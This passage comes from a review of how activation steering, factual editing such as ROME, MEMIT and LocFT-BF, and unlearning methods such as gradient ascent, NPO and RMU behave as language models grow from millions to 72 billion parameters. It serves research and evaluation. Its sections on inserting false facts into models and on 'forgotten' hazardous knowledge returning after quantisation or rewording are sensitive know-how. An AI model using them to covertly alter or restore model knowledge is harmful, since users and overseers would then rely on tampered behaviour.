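The aggregate scores also include results from weak, moderate and strong steering. They measure how well a model responds across a range of strengths, which matters to someone who cannot tune each vector carefully, but not how well each model performs at its own best strength. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to OLMo because they tested only one family at two sizes.

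Stronger steering usually made answers shorter in the 7B model and longer in the 32B model. Longer answers are more likely to contain a fault, but also more likely to contain repetition, so length may have affected the comparison. The combined score does not separate out any such effect.

Steering was unreliable even on the 7B model, despite its lead. Deshpande and colleagues used only that model to generate data for the main classifier tests. Classifiers trained on its steered answers beat those trained on prompted answers in 29 of 112 runs, and never in the toxicity runs.

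### Results across many concepts

The best-known evidence that steering improves with model size comes from the *Science* study whose 512 concepts Davarmanesh and colleagues reused. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) quotes the study's statement that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". The study's researchers tested open models, including Llama and DeepSeek, but could not test closed ones such as Claude.

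They find steering vectors with recursive feature machines, which Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aggregate and conquer*, an earlier version of the work. At each layer, they train a nonlinear predictor f to tell from an activation a whether a prompt contains the concept. They then measure which changes to the activation would most affect the prediction, using the matrix

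M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(aᵢ) ∇f(aᵢ)ᵀ,

where ∇f(aᵢ) is the gradient of the predictor at the i-th training activation. Next, they retrain the predictor so that the influential directions count for more, and repeat. The steering vector is the top eigenvector of M, the single direction to which the predictions are most sensitive. CAA uses only the difference between two averages, so it may miss a direction that a more flexible predictor can find.

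Testing many concepts reduces the risk that the result reflects one unusually easy or hard behaviour. But the "newer and larger" models differ in both training and size, so the higher success rate could come from newer training, size, or both.

Davarmanesh and colleagues provide a closer comparison with the same concepts. The averages they found for Llama changed direction depending on how they labelled the training prompts. The five classes of concept also disagree with one another. With plain labels, the success rates were:

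| Class of concept | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 72.7% | 56.6% | 60.6% |
| Places to love | 77.9% | 88.8% | 89.4% |
| Famous people | 62.7% | 90.1% | 79.0% |
| Fields of expertise | 78.6% | 87.5% | 63.5% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 91.8% | 81.2% |

Testing only famous people would suggest that steering improves greatly with size, while testing only fears would suggest the opposite. The larger models' greater knowledge of famous people does not seem to explain the first result. With graded labels, the 8B model reached 93.6% on famous people, ahead of Llama-3.1-70B at 76.3% and Llama-3.3-70B at 87.6%. The 8B model evidently knew enough to imitate them, and the plain labels had produced a poor vector.

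Llama-3.3-70B, which is newer than Llama-3.1-70B but the same size, was not consistently easier to steer either. With plain labels, it did better on fears and places but worse on the other three classes. With graded labels, it did better on all five.

Model size also affected which layers were best to steer. Davarmanesh and colleagues ranked the layers by how strongly the chosen token attended to the instruction that introduced the concept, then steered different numbers of layers for 25 concepts. The 8B model did best with every layer steered. Llama-3.3-70B did best with about 70 of its 80 layers steered, though steering about half worked nearly as well. In the larger models, a small group of layers tended to rank highest, and the position of that group differed between Llama and Qwen. A setting such as "the middle layers" could therefore work in a small model but miss the most useful layers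 in a large one.

### Growth among small models

Steering can also fail because a model has not learned the concept well enough. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, examined this with the logit lens, which applies a model's final prediction step to the activations of an earlier layer. If this gives the right next word, the earlier layer already represents the answer in a form the final step can decode.

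Billa built sets of prompts with two possible one-token answers, on topics such as continents or whether a number is odd or even. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations for the two answers. In five models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, steering tended to have a stronger effect on sets where the logit lens was more accurate, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. In Llama 8B, steering raised the probability of the target continent by 0.77. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, the change was typically less than 0.01.

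The final prediction step is approximately linear, so adding a vector to an activation roughly adds the vector's own score for each word to the model's score for that word. Steering works if the vector gives the target word a high score. A vector that separates two groups of activations may instead give high scores to unrelated words, and adding it may then change the model's output without moving it towards the target.

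In the Pythia family, the number of concepts that Billa counts as steerable rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with no gain between 2.8 and 6.9 billion. This criterion is generous, because a concept counted as steerable if the logit lens reached more than 10% accuracy at its best layer, whether or not steering had a large effect. The average change in the target word's probability more than tripled, from 0.011 to 0.037, but was still under 4 percentage points.

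The increase probably reflects what the models had learned. In another model, Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens did far better on questions the model answered correctly than on those it got wrong. A 160-million-parameter model that cannot answer a question has little for a vector to strengthen. This is a good reason to expect steering to improve as very small models grow, but it is weak evidence about the step from 8 to 70 billion parameters, because models of both sizes usually know simple facts of this kind.

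Billa also found that logit lens accuracy in Qwen-1.5B predicted how strongly the same concepts would respond to steering in Llama 8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Small models may therefore help researchers choose which concepts to try first in larger ones. Both models are small, though, and the result covers only single-word answers.

The strength of a vector transfers much less well. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tests 150 concepts and 50 prompts on three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. One method needed strengths more than 20 times lower in Llama 3.2 3B than in the other two models. The results also cast doubt on the idea that small models are easy to control. An ordinary difference-of-averages vector succeeded in only 16% of cases on Llama 3.2 3B, with 9% for surface features such as emoji or punctuation and about 20% for more abstract concepts.

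The 16% figure and the success rates above 90% in the 512-concept tests come from different concepts, methods and scoring rules, so the gap between them cannot measure the effect of model size. But with results this far apart, a single number for "small models" would be misleading.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in almost every choice that affects the answer:

| Models | Target | Layers and strengths | Change with size |
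|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2: 7B, 13B, 70B | Choosing a refusal | One layer, one strength | Weaker |
| Llama 3: 8B, 70B | Choosing answers that show a trait | One layer, many strengths | Same peak |
| OLMo 2: 7B, 32B | Writing faulty answers | All layers, ten strengths | Weaker in most configurations |
| Mixed models in *Science* | Short written answers on 512 concepts | Nearly all layers, best strength per question | Stronger |
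| Pythia: 160M to 6.9B | Predicting one word | Best layer, one strength | Stronger, then level |

Part of the conflict may come from how many layers were steered. When Hao and colleagues steered one layer, the 70B model needed a higher strength than the 8B model. When Davarmanesh and colleagues steered nearly every layer in the Llama 3.1 models, the 70B model became incoherent at a lower strength, perhaps because the vectors were added at more layers and their effects accumulated. A researcher who reuses a small model's strength on a large one could therefore steer too weakly with one layer and too strongly with nearly all of them. Either mistake would make the large model look harder to control.

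The results also depend on how the steering strength is chosen. The 512-concept tests count only the best answer across strengths, whereas the OLMo comparison covers good and bad strengths together. A larger model that steers very well, but only within a narrow range of strengths, could therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second. Separate curves for success and side effects in each model would show whether this happens, but only Hao and colleagues plot the behaviour of a small and a large model over a wide range of strengths, and only for one-layer steering.

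The Llama 3 comparison is the best evidence on whether CAA stops working in large models, because it uses one method, chooses a layer for each model and varies the steering strength. The peak effects were equal, which is strong evidence that CAA does not inevitably become less effective between 8 and 70 billion parameters, at least on familiar two-option questions. The Llama 2 result is much weaker evidence, because a fixed strength could produce the same pattern.

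The OLMo result is harder to dismiss because it covers several targets and methods and is based on the longer answers people want from a model. It is a good reason to expect steering to lose some effectiveness in larger models in practice, though better tuning could recover part of the loss. The *Science* result is broader and shows that large open models remain steerable, but the improvement it found can't be attributed to size alone. Size also probably does not affect all steering in the same direction, since the Llama 3.1 comparison found a difference between classes of concept.

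Small-model demonstrations therefore correctly suggested that steering would have an effect at 70 billion parameters. They are a poorer guide to the strength, the layers and the side effects, which researchers have to measure again on the larger model. At the same steering strength, the larger Llama 3 model's MMLU score fell clearly more than the smaller model's, which is a more specific reason for caution than the claim that large models resist steering.

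### Beyond 70 billion parameters

None of the comparisons within a model family goes above 70 billion parameters, and much of the newest work uses far smaller models. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested several families and sizes, but only up to 8 billion parameters. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, from October 2026, introduces a method and compares it with six others on models of 8 to 9 billion parameters.

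Outside researchers could in principle extend the comparison to open models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Successfully steering one of them would show that steering is possible at that size, but researchers would also need to test smaller models from the same family to learn whether control becomes easier or harder as models grow.

Many very large open models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a model may have hundreds of billions of parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each token. A comparison would have to report both the total parameter count and the number used per token, along with the model's depth and the width of its residual stream, since a steering vector acts on that stream.

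## Editing stored facts in small and large models

Large models appear even less often in research on knowledge editing than in research on steering. The widest comparison of sizes within one model family used a form of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest model learned new answers as reliably as the smallest, but applied them to reworded questions less often. Most tests of the better-known methods, which try to locate a fact before changing it, stop near 7 billion parameters. At every size, the success rate depends heavily on how strict the test is.

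### How ROME rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), mainly to test a theory about where GPT models store facts. One of its examples is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle".

They first used causal tracing, ROME's noise-and-restore search, to find the activations that matter most to the answer. They saved every activation from a normal run, then added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run with one saved activation put back. The effect of that activation is

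P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise).

In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

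The second step treats an MLP's output matrix W as a key-value store. The key k is the pattern of neuron activity that the subject produces, and the value Wk is the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes a key k\* for the subject and a new value v\*. It gets k\* by averaging the keys from about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle". It uses gradient descent to find a v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower.

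ROME then changes the matrix in one calculation:

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*),

where C describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the fraction and leaves exactly v\*. For any other key k, the MLP's output changes by s(k)(v\* − Wk\*), where

s(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Ideally, s(k) would be close to 1 when a prompt refers to the Space Needle and close to 0 otherwise, but the formula guarantees neither. In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured a normalised version of this similarity in Llama 2 7B. Rephrasing the subject generally cut this similarity from 1 to below 0.4. An edit that makes the model place Slovenia in Antarctica therefore often fails when the prompt says "Republic of Slovenia" instead.

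### From one edit to thousands

ROME edits one fact in one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced MEMIT, an extension of ROME that edits many facts at once. MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers because smaller weight changes tend to be more robust.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, MEMIT usually edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds a vector z that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream at layer 8. Then it works upwards from layer 3, and at each layer l it asks the MLP to supply

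r = (z − h) / (L − l + 1),

where L is the last edited layer and h is the current activation there. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT recalculates the gap after each step because every edit alters the activations above it.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 XL, ROME amplifies the signal at the one layer it edits by a factor of about 35, while MEMIT makes smaller changes at each layer it edits. MEMIT's new answers gain most of their lead in later attention layers, which the edit did not change.

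### Scoring an edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues also built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. It tests the Space Needle edit in three ways:

- **Efficacy:** on the original prompt, does the model now give "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle"?
- **Paraphrase:** does it do the same when the prompt has different wording?
- **Locality:** for another landmark in Seattle, such as Pike Place Market, does "Seattle" still have the higher probability? CounterFact calls this the neighbourhood score.

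These scores are lenient. Suppose that, on a reworded prompt, the edited model gives Paris a 4% probability, Seattle 3%, and some other word 30%. The edit passes the paraphrase test, although the model would probably not write "Paris". An edit also passes the locality test if it raises the probability of Paris for Pike Place Market from 1% to 25% while Seattle stays at 30%. Meng and colleagues therefore also reported the average differences in probability.

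The early scores were very high:

| Model | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B), unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL with ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J (6B), unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J with ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-J also reached 100% efficacy, but its locality score was only 10.3%, so ROME's achievement was changing one fact without changing neighbouring facts. These results give no evidence that editing becomes less effective between 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues also made modest claims for ROME. They described it as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, and noted that people found its text somewhat less fluent than text from a model with constrained fine-tuning.

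### Results above 7 billion parameters

Some early editing methods failed on bigger models. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, compared several methods, including two that train a separate network to turn a correction into weight changes. One of these, KnowledgeEditor, succeeded in 98% of tests on a BART model with 139 million parameters, but in only 3% and 4% on T5 models with 2.8 and 11 billion. The other, their own method MEND, succeeded in 98%, 88% and 89% of tests on the same three models. Fine-tuning on the single corrected example succeeded in 96%, 58% and 87%, so it worked better on the larger T5 model than the smaller one. MEND and fine-tuning could still edit the larger models, so KnowledgeEditor's failure there was a fault in that method.

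Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, took ROME and MEMIT to two models above 10 billion parameters. These are their results on ZsRE, a set of factual questions:

| Method and test | GPT-J (6B) | OPT-13B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, edited question | 99.2% | 22.2% | 99.3% |
| ROME, reworded question | 94.9% | 6.1% | 95.5% |
| MEMIT, edited question | 99.2% | 8.0% | 77.3% |
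| MEMIT, reworded question | 87.2% | 2.9% | 71.4% |

Both methods have to invert the matrix C, which had no inverse in OPT-13B, and an approximate solution did not work well either. Size can't be the reason ROME failed on OPT-13B, because ROME worked as well on the 20-billion-parameter model as on GPT-J. Testing only GPT-J and OPT-13B would have wrongly suggested that editing stops working in larger models.

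MEMIT's decline on GPT-NeoX-20B is harder to explain. Yao and colleagues attribute it to the method's need for matrix calculations at several layers, which is plausible, but they did not test this. MEMIT's developers had reported thousands of edits on the same model, so different settings may partly explain the decline. On CounterFact the decline was smaller, from 99.9% to 87.2% on the edited statement and from 73.1% to 70.3% on rewordings.

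Most paraphrase tests keep the subject's name and reword the rest, so they miss the failure that Yan and colleagues describe. Yao and colleagues also tested questions that replaced the name with an alias. ROME's success rate on these was only 37% on GPT-J and 45% on GPT-NeoX-20B. On questions that required one step of reasoning from the new fact, it was 51% on both models. The easier paraphrase tests had overstated how well edits carry over to related questions, but the larger model did no worse than the smaller one on the harder questions.

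The amount of computation required is the main reason there are so few tests on larger models. The matrix C has one row and one column for each neuron in the MLP. Each MLP in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons, so C has about 206 million entries. Llama 3 70B has twice as many neurons per MLP, so C has four times as many entries and takes roughly eight times as much work to invert. Estimating C also requires running the model on a lot of text. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used 100,000 samples, and 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J then took about nine hours. AlphaEdit, a newer relative of MEMIT, needs another large matrix to keep its updates from disturbing other knowledge. A well-funded laboratory could afford all this at 70 billion parameters, so the shortage of tests doesn't mean that the methods would fail there.

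### Fine-tuning from 7 to 72 billion parameters

Fine-tuning needs none of these matrices. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning had a poor reputation in this field because researchers had used it badly. They usually trained the model to memorise one new fact before moving to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Going through the whole set repeatedly, as in normal training, raised one method's success on 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B from 75.3% to 99.7%. Updating on small batches of facts also damaged the model's general abilities less. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, usually trains just one MLP matrix in one layer.

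A further test used LocFT-BF to insert 1,000 facts into Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. Success on the edited questions was about 99% at every size. Success on reworded questions fell from 83% at 7 billion parameters to 78–79% at 14 billion, 68–70% at 32 billion and 65–68% at 72 billion.

This is the best evidence that editing gets weaker in one respect as models grow. The models come from one family, the decline is steady, and it is much larger than the difference between the two settings tried at each size. But size may not be the only cause. Yang and colleagues searched for the best layer only in the 7-billion-parameter model, and they trained on only one wording of each fact. On a different dataset, adding varied text before each prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter model's paraphrase score from 12% to 45%. No one has checked whether this would close the gap at 72 billion parameters. Large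 models may also store a fact in several places, which could explain why edits to them spread less.

How the best layer moves with size is still unknown. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model it was layer 6, the seventh of 28. For the larger models, Yang and colleagues either used layer 6 again or chose the layer at the same relative depth, which is layer 19 of 80 in the 72-billion-parameter model. Both rules worked for LocFT-BF. The choice mattered far more for two rival methods on the 14-billion-parameter model:

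| Method | 7B | 14B, same layer numbers | 14B, same relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLEdit | 37.3% | 8.9% | 30.5% |
| UltraEdit | 44.1% | 12.5% | 34.2% |

Both methods seem to become far less effective when the model doubles in size if they edit the same layer numbers as in the small model. Editing at the same relative depth avoids most of this drop. As with steering, the best layer varies between model families. In Llama 3 8B, it was layer 22 of 32.

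### How much of the success comes from the test

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editing methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Under the usual tests, the average success rate on the edited question was about 96%. They then built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 ordinary questions, and scored the models' answers as they would score any question-answering system. On questions that Llama 2 7B had got wrong before editing, the six methods averaged 38.5%.

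Two testing practices account for most of the difference. The first is teacher forcing. When the correct answer is several tokens long, the usual test supplies the correct earlier tokens before the model predicts the next one, so a model that would have got the first word wrong still gets credit for the rest. The second is cutting the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides whatever the model would have written next. After an edit about when April Fools' Day ends, one model answered that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". The usual test would have scored only "April 1st".

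Cutting off the output made the larger difference. On Llama 3 8B, without any instructions, ROME scored 95% when the researchers cut the answer to the correct length and 48% when the model decided where to stop. A fine-tuning method's score fell from 100% to 20%. Part of this problem is easy to fix, because the edits taught the models an answer but not where to end it. In later work on fine-tuning, Yang, Tang and colleagues added an end-of-text marker to every target answer.

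The 38.5% average also combines widely different results, so it is not a general success rate for editing. ROME fell from 95.5% to 58.5% on Llama 2 7B, while GRACE, which stores edits in a separate codebook, fell from 98.3% to 1.2%. Even ROME's result is much worse than the original papers suggested.

Changing the test lowered ROME's score by 37 points on a single small model, far more than any difference Yao and colleagues found for ROME between 6 and 20 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues used the easier test, while Yang, Tang and colleagues let the models generate their own answers, so comparing MEMIT's 77% at 20 billion parameters with LocFT-BF's 99% at 72 billion shows almost nothing about the effect of size. The *Mirage* results support the complaint that early demonstrations overstated control, but they do so for small models.

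### Long streams of edits

In most early tests, researchers edited one fact, scored the model and then restored the original weights. Anyone keeping a model up to date would have to leave earlier edits in place. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) shows that as edits accumulate in GPT-J, the model slowly loses earlier edits and other abilities, and then breaks down. With MEMIT, the model takes more edits before breaking down than with ROME. Yao and colleagues likewise found that ROME worked for 10 edits in a row but not for 100.

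Under the stricter scoring in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, ROME's success rate after 1,000 edits in a row was 0.1% on all three models. The five methods other than fine-tuning averaged about 3%, and fine-tuning reached 40.5%. The edits also badly damaged unrelated knowledge. Giving MEMIT all 1,000 facts in one batch improved its results, but no method exceeded 30% in the batch-size tests on Llama 3 8B.

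More recent results show that the collapse depends on the model as well as the method. In *ALOE*, Li, Xu and Xu (2026) tested several editors on streams of 839 to 1,301 facts. On Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their efficacy on CounterFact. On Qwen3-8B, ROME still gave the new answer about 98% of the time, but its locality was 0.20 or lower on a scale where 1 means unrelated answers stayed the same. These models are nearly the same size, so size cannot explain the difference.

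ALOE, the paper's own method, adds a learned gate to each edit so that the edit activates only on relevant prompts. It kept efficacy above 0.95 and locality above 0.98 on all three models. But the gate often stays shut when a prompt is reworded, so success on those prompts was only 22% to 47%.

LocFT-BF has handled far more edits. After 100,000 of them, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 99.8% of the edited questions and 57.6% of the reworded ones, and its average score on general benchmarks fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. This is partly because LocFT-BF trains repeatedly on the whole collection of facts, which is easier than adding each new fact without seeing the old ones again, as ROME has to. That works well for someone who can store the list of edits and retrain, and it shows that a large model has room for 100,000 new facts. But it is closer to ordinary training than to the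 precise repair of a known mechanism that ROME seemed to offer.

### Editing away from where the fact seems to be

Locate-then-edit methods are based on the assumption that researchers can learn where to change a fact by finding where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, because causal tracing locates facts in the early and middle layers on average. It often located individual facts elsewhere, including in layers 16 to 20. If location mattered, editing layer 6 should have worked best for the facts located there.

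Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. The correlation between the two was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The layer that ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which left little variation for causal tracing to predict. That is a reason to be careful, but they found the same pattern with other measures of success, other editing methods and variants of the task such as erasing a fact. In their best case, an artificial task designed to resemble causal tracing, the tracing results raised the explained variation by only about 3 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could hold a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. LocFT-BF fits this idea,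 since training almost any part of any layer in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters was enough to insert new answers.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) goes further, but studies truthfulness rather than stored facts. An earlier method had identified the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false. Adding simple steering vectors at those heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads usually had very little effect. That looks like good evidence that the 16 heads control truthfulness.

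Once training was used to find the best edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to training the attention layers throughout the model. Of 24 heads chosen at random, 5 each matched the full result on its own, and none of those 5 had stood out in the original search. The simple vectors had favoured the selected heads because the same activation statistics determined both which heads to choose and what to add to them.

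These results suggest that editing, like steering, does not require a complete understanding of the model's internals. But neither study tested a large model, and Hase and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for models above 6 billion parameters.

The same results are a problem for safety plans that rely on understanding the model. A successful edit is weak evidence that the researcher has found the mechanism, because edits at many other locations might have worked as well. Yan and colleagues argue that ROME-style edits add a new value that outweighs the old one and leave the original knowledge in place. This may be good enough for updating the name of a prime minister, but it would be a serious weakness when removing dangerous knowledge, because the old answer must not come back under a different prompt.

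Causal tracing was still useful because it pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME does work better than at other tokens. Such general findings can help a researcher design a method, but to learn which layer to edit for a particular fact, or what else the edit will change, the researcher has to test the edited model.

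## Unlearning in small and large models

Unlearning has a stricter aim than knowledge editing, because the old answer must not come back. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that most experiments use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Within that range, larger models tend to keep more of their other abilities after unlearning, but in some tests they also keep more of the knowledge they were supposed to lose.

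### Training a model to forget

The researcher starts with two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, such as questions and answers about one person, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. Training then minimises a combined loss:

L = L_forget + λ L_retain,

where λ is the weight on the retained examples. L_retain is usually the ordinary prediction error on the retain set, or a penalty for drifting away from the original model's predictions.

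Gradient ascent, the simplest choice for L_forget, reverses normal training. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, the loss is the average over the forget set of

log π(y | x).

Minimising this loss makes the old answers less likely. The loss has no lower limit, so training keeps reducing an answer's probability long after it has become improbable, and *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) warns that this can damage the whole model. In an extreme case from *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026), gradient ascent without a retain set cut a 7-billion-parameter model's score on forgotten BBC news articles to zero, but also cut its score on the articles it should have kept from 55% to zero.

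Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits the push by comparing the model with its original version, π₀. Its loss is the average over the forget set of

−(2/β) log σ(−βr), with r = log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) and β is a constant. Differentiating with respect to log π gives the strength of the push, 2σ(βr). At the start r is 0, so the strength is 1, the same as for gradient ascent. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.02 once the answer is 100 times less likely than it was. A variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer.

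Representation misdirection (RMU) acts on a model's activations instead of its answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. RMU trains the model to move its activations on forget-set text towards a random vector while keeping those on retain-set text close to the originals. The later layers therefore receive something close to noise when a hazardous topic comes up.

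### Suppression and removal

Training a model to stop giving an answer may suppress the answer without removing the knowledge behind it. A different prompt or a small change to the weights may then bring the answer back.

Direct questions are the easiest test and show only whether the trained response is gone. Paraphrased questions show whether the forgetting extends beyond the original wording. Related tasks require the same fact in another form, such as completing a biography or judging whether a statement is true. The most demanding common test is to train the model briefly on further text and see how quickly the knowledge returns. A model that never had the knowledge would have to learn it from scratch, so fast recovery suggests the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed.

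Sometimes the knowledge returns without any training. Di Gennaro and colleagues used SimNPO to make a model forget passages from the Harry Potter books, and its score for reproducing them fell to 0 out of 100. After they rounded the model's weights to four bits, the score rose to 71, compared with 94 for the original model at the same precision. Comparisons of unlearning across model sizes therefore also need equal numerical precision.

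*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) tests for leftover knowledge inside an unlearned model by copying its activations into another run and measuring how much of the forgotten answer they still support. At 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the test correctly ranked a set of reference models by how much of the forget set had been left out of their training. Scores were slightly lower in larger models because leaving out the same data changed their activations less, so scores at 1 and 8 billion parameters aren't quite comparable.

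### Facts that survive in biographies

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested whether facts that a model has seen often are harder to unlearn. They invented 10,000 people and trained GPT-2 models with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters on their biographies. One group of people appeared ten times as often as the others. They also trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people, which taught the models to correctly answer about 80% of questions about the other half.

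The researchers then unlearned one type of fact at a time, such as a person's employer, using only questions and answers. They tested the model by asking it questions and by having it complete biographies. In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent reduced question-answering accuracy to below 20% for both frequent and rare people, but biography-completion accuracy ended about 20 points higher for the frequent group than for the rare group. Frequent facts were harder to unlearn at all four model sizes.

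The gap between the two tests also widened with model size. With both gradient ascent and SimNPO, larger models lost the ability to answer the questions but kept more of the same facts in biographies. Someone who used only the question test would have concluded that unlearning worked better in the larger models.

Part of this trend may come from the training settings. Krishnan and colleagues used a lower learning rate and a heavier weight on retained examples for the two larger models. Both choices weaken unlearning, which could explain why more of the biographies remained, but not why question-answering performance fell at least as much as in the smaller models. All four models are also tiny; the largest has about one-thirtieth as many parameters as a 7-billion-parameter model.

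Frequency also had an effect in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. "China" and "Beijing" occur close together about 28 million times in that data, and "Aruba" and "Oranjestad" about 44,000 times. When unlearning reduced other abilities by the same amount, the model forgot frequent facts less thoroughly than rare ones. In some runs it stopped answering questions about the frequent facts but kept at least 99% of its original score on judging the same answers true or false.

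This is a problem for safety uses, because a large model's training data may cover a dangerous subject many times in many forms. It also makes invented facts an easy test, since they usually appear in just one small dataset.

The measured side effects also depended on the test. OLMo-7B became considerably worse at answering ordinary questions, while its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks did not fall. A study that checks for damage only with multiple-choice questions could miss most of it.

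### Memorisation from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

Di Gennaro and colleagues ran a similar comparison on larger models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors, and then had them unlearn a tenth of the set. They used two unlearning methods, SimNPO and their own MASC. MASC lowers the score of each token to be forgotten until it no longer clearly beats the model's most likely alternatives, then stops. On a separate 7-billion-parameter model, MASC took about 90 seconds, while the other methods took about 5 to 16 minutes.

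They measured how many words the models' answers shared with the correct ones, for both the original questions and paraphrases. To each score s they fitted a power law,

s = CNᵃ,

where N is the number of parameters and a is the exponent. An exponent of zero means that size makes no difference.

| Score | Before unlearning | After SimNPO | After MASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten authors, original questions | 0.269 | −0.004 | 0.018 |
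| Forgotten authors, paraphrases | 0.111 | 0.019 | −0.041 |
| Retained ability | – | 0.149 | 0.157 |

Before unlearning, verbatim memorisation grew much faster with model size than recall on paraphrases. For a 14-fold increase in parameters, from 0.5 to 7 billion, the fitted curves predict that the verbatim score doubles (14^0.269 ≈ 2.0) and the paraphrase score rises by about a third (14^0.111 ≈ 1.3). After unlearning, scores for forgotten authors were in a similar range at every size, while retained ability rose from about 0.4 in the smallest model to about 0.6 in the largest.

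The flat scores are encouraging, but they may reflect a floor in the measure. After unlearning, the models' answers to the original questions scored about 0.4, as did those of a Llama 2 7B model that had never trained on the forgotten authors. Wrong answers can still score that high because they share many words with the correct ones. At that level, the measure can't detect any remaining knowledge. The rise in retained ability is also ambiguous, since larger models probably had more ability before unlearning.

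Di Gennaro and colleagues got a worse result with a stricter test, which checked whether unlearned 7-billion-parameter models were statistically distinguishable from one that had never seen the forget set. On TOFU, all the unlearned models were easy to tell apart from that model, with p-values below one in a million. They conclude that current methods do not offer dependable privacy guarantees.

### Two results that fit together

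The Qwen study finds that model size hardly affects forgetting, while the GPT-2 study finds that larger models retain more knowledge that their answers don't reveal. These findings can both be right. Training a model not to answer questions about someone can also suppress its answers to paraphrased questions, yet leave the facts available for completing a biography. The Qwen models had learned about the TOFU authors only through questions and answers, so there was no other format in which to test for the facts. The two studies also cover non-overlapping ranges of model size.

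Testing the Qwen models on biographies would help settle the matter. Researchers would have to teach the models the same facts in both forms, have them unlearn only the questions, and include at each size a model that had never seen the facts.

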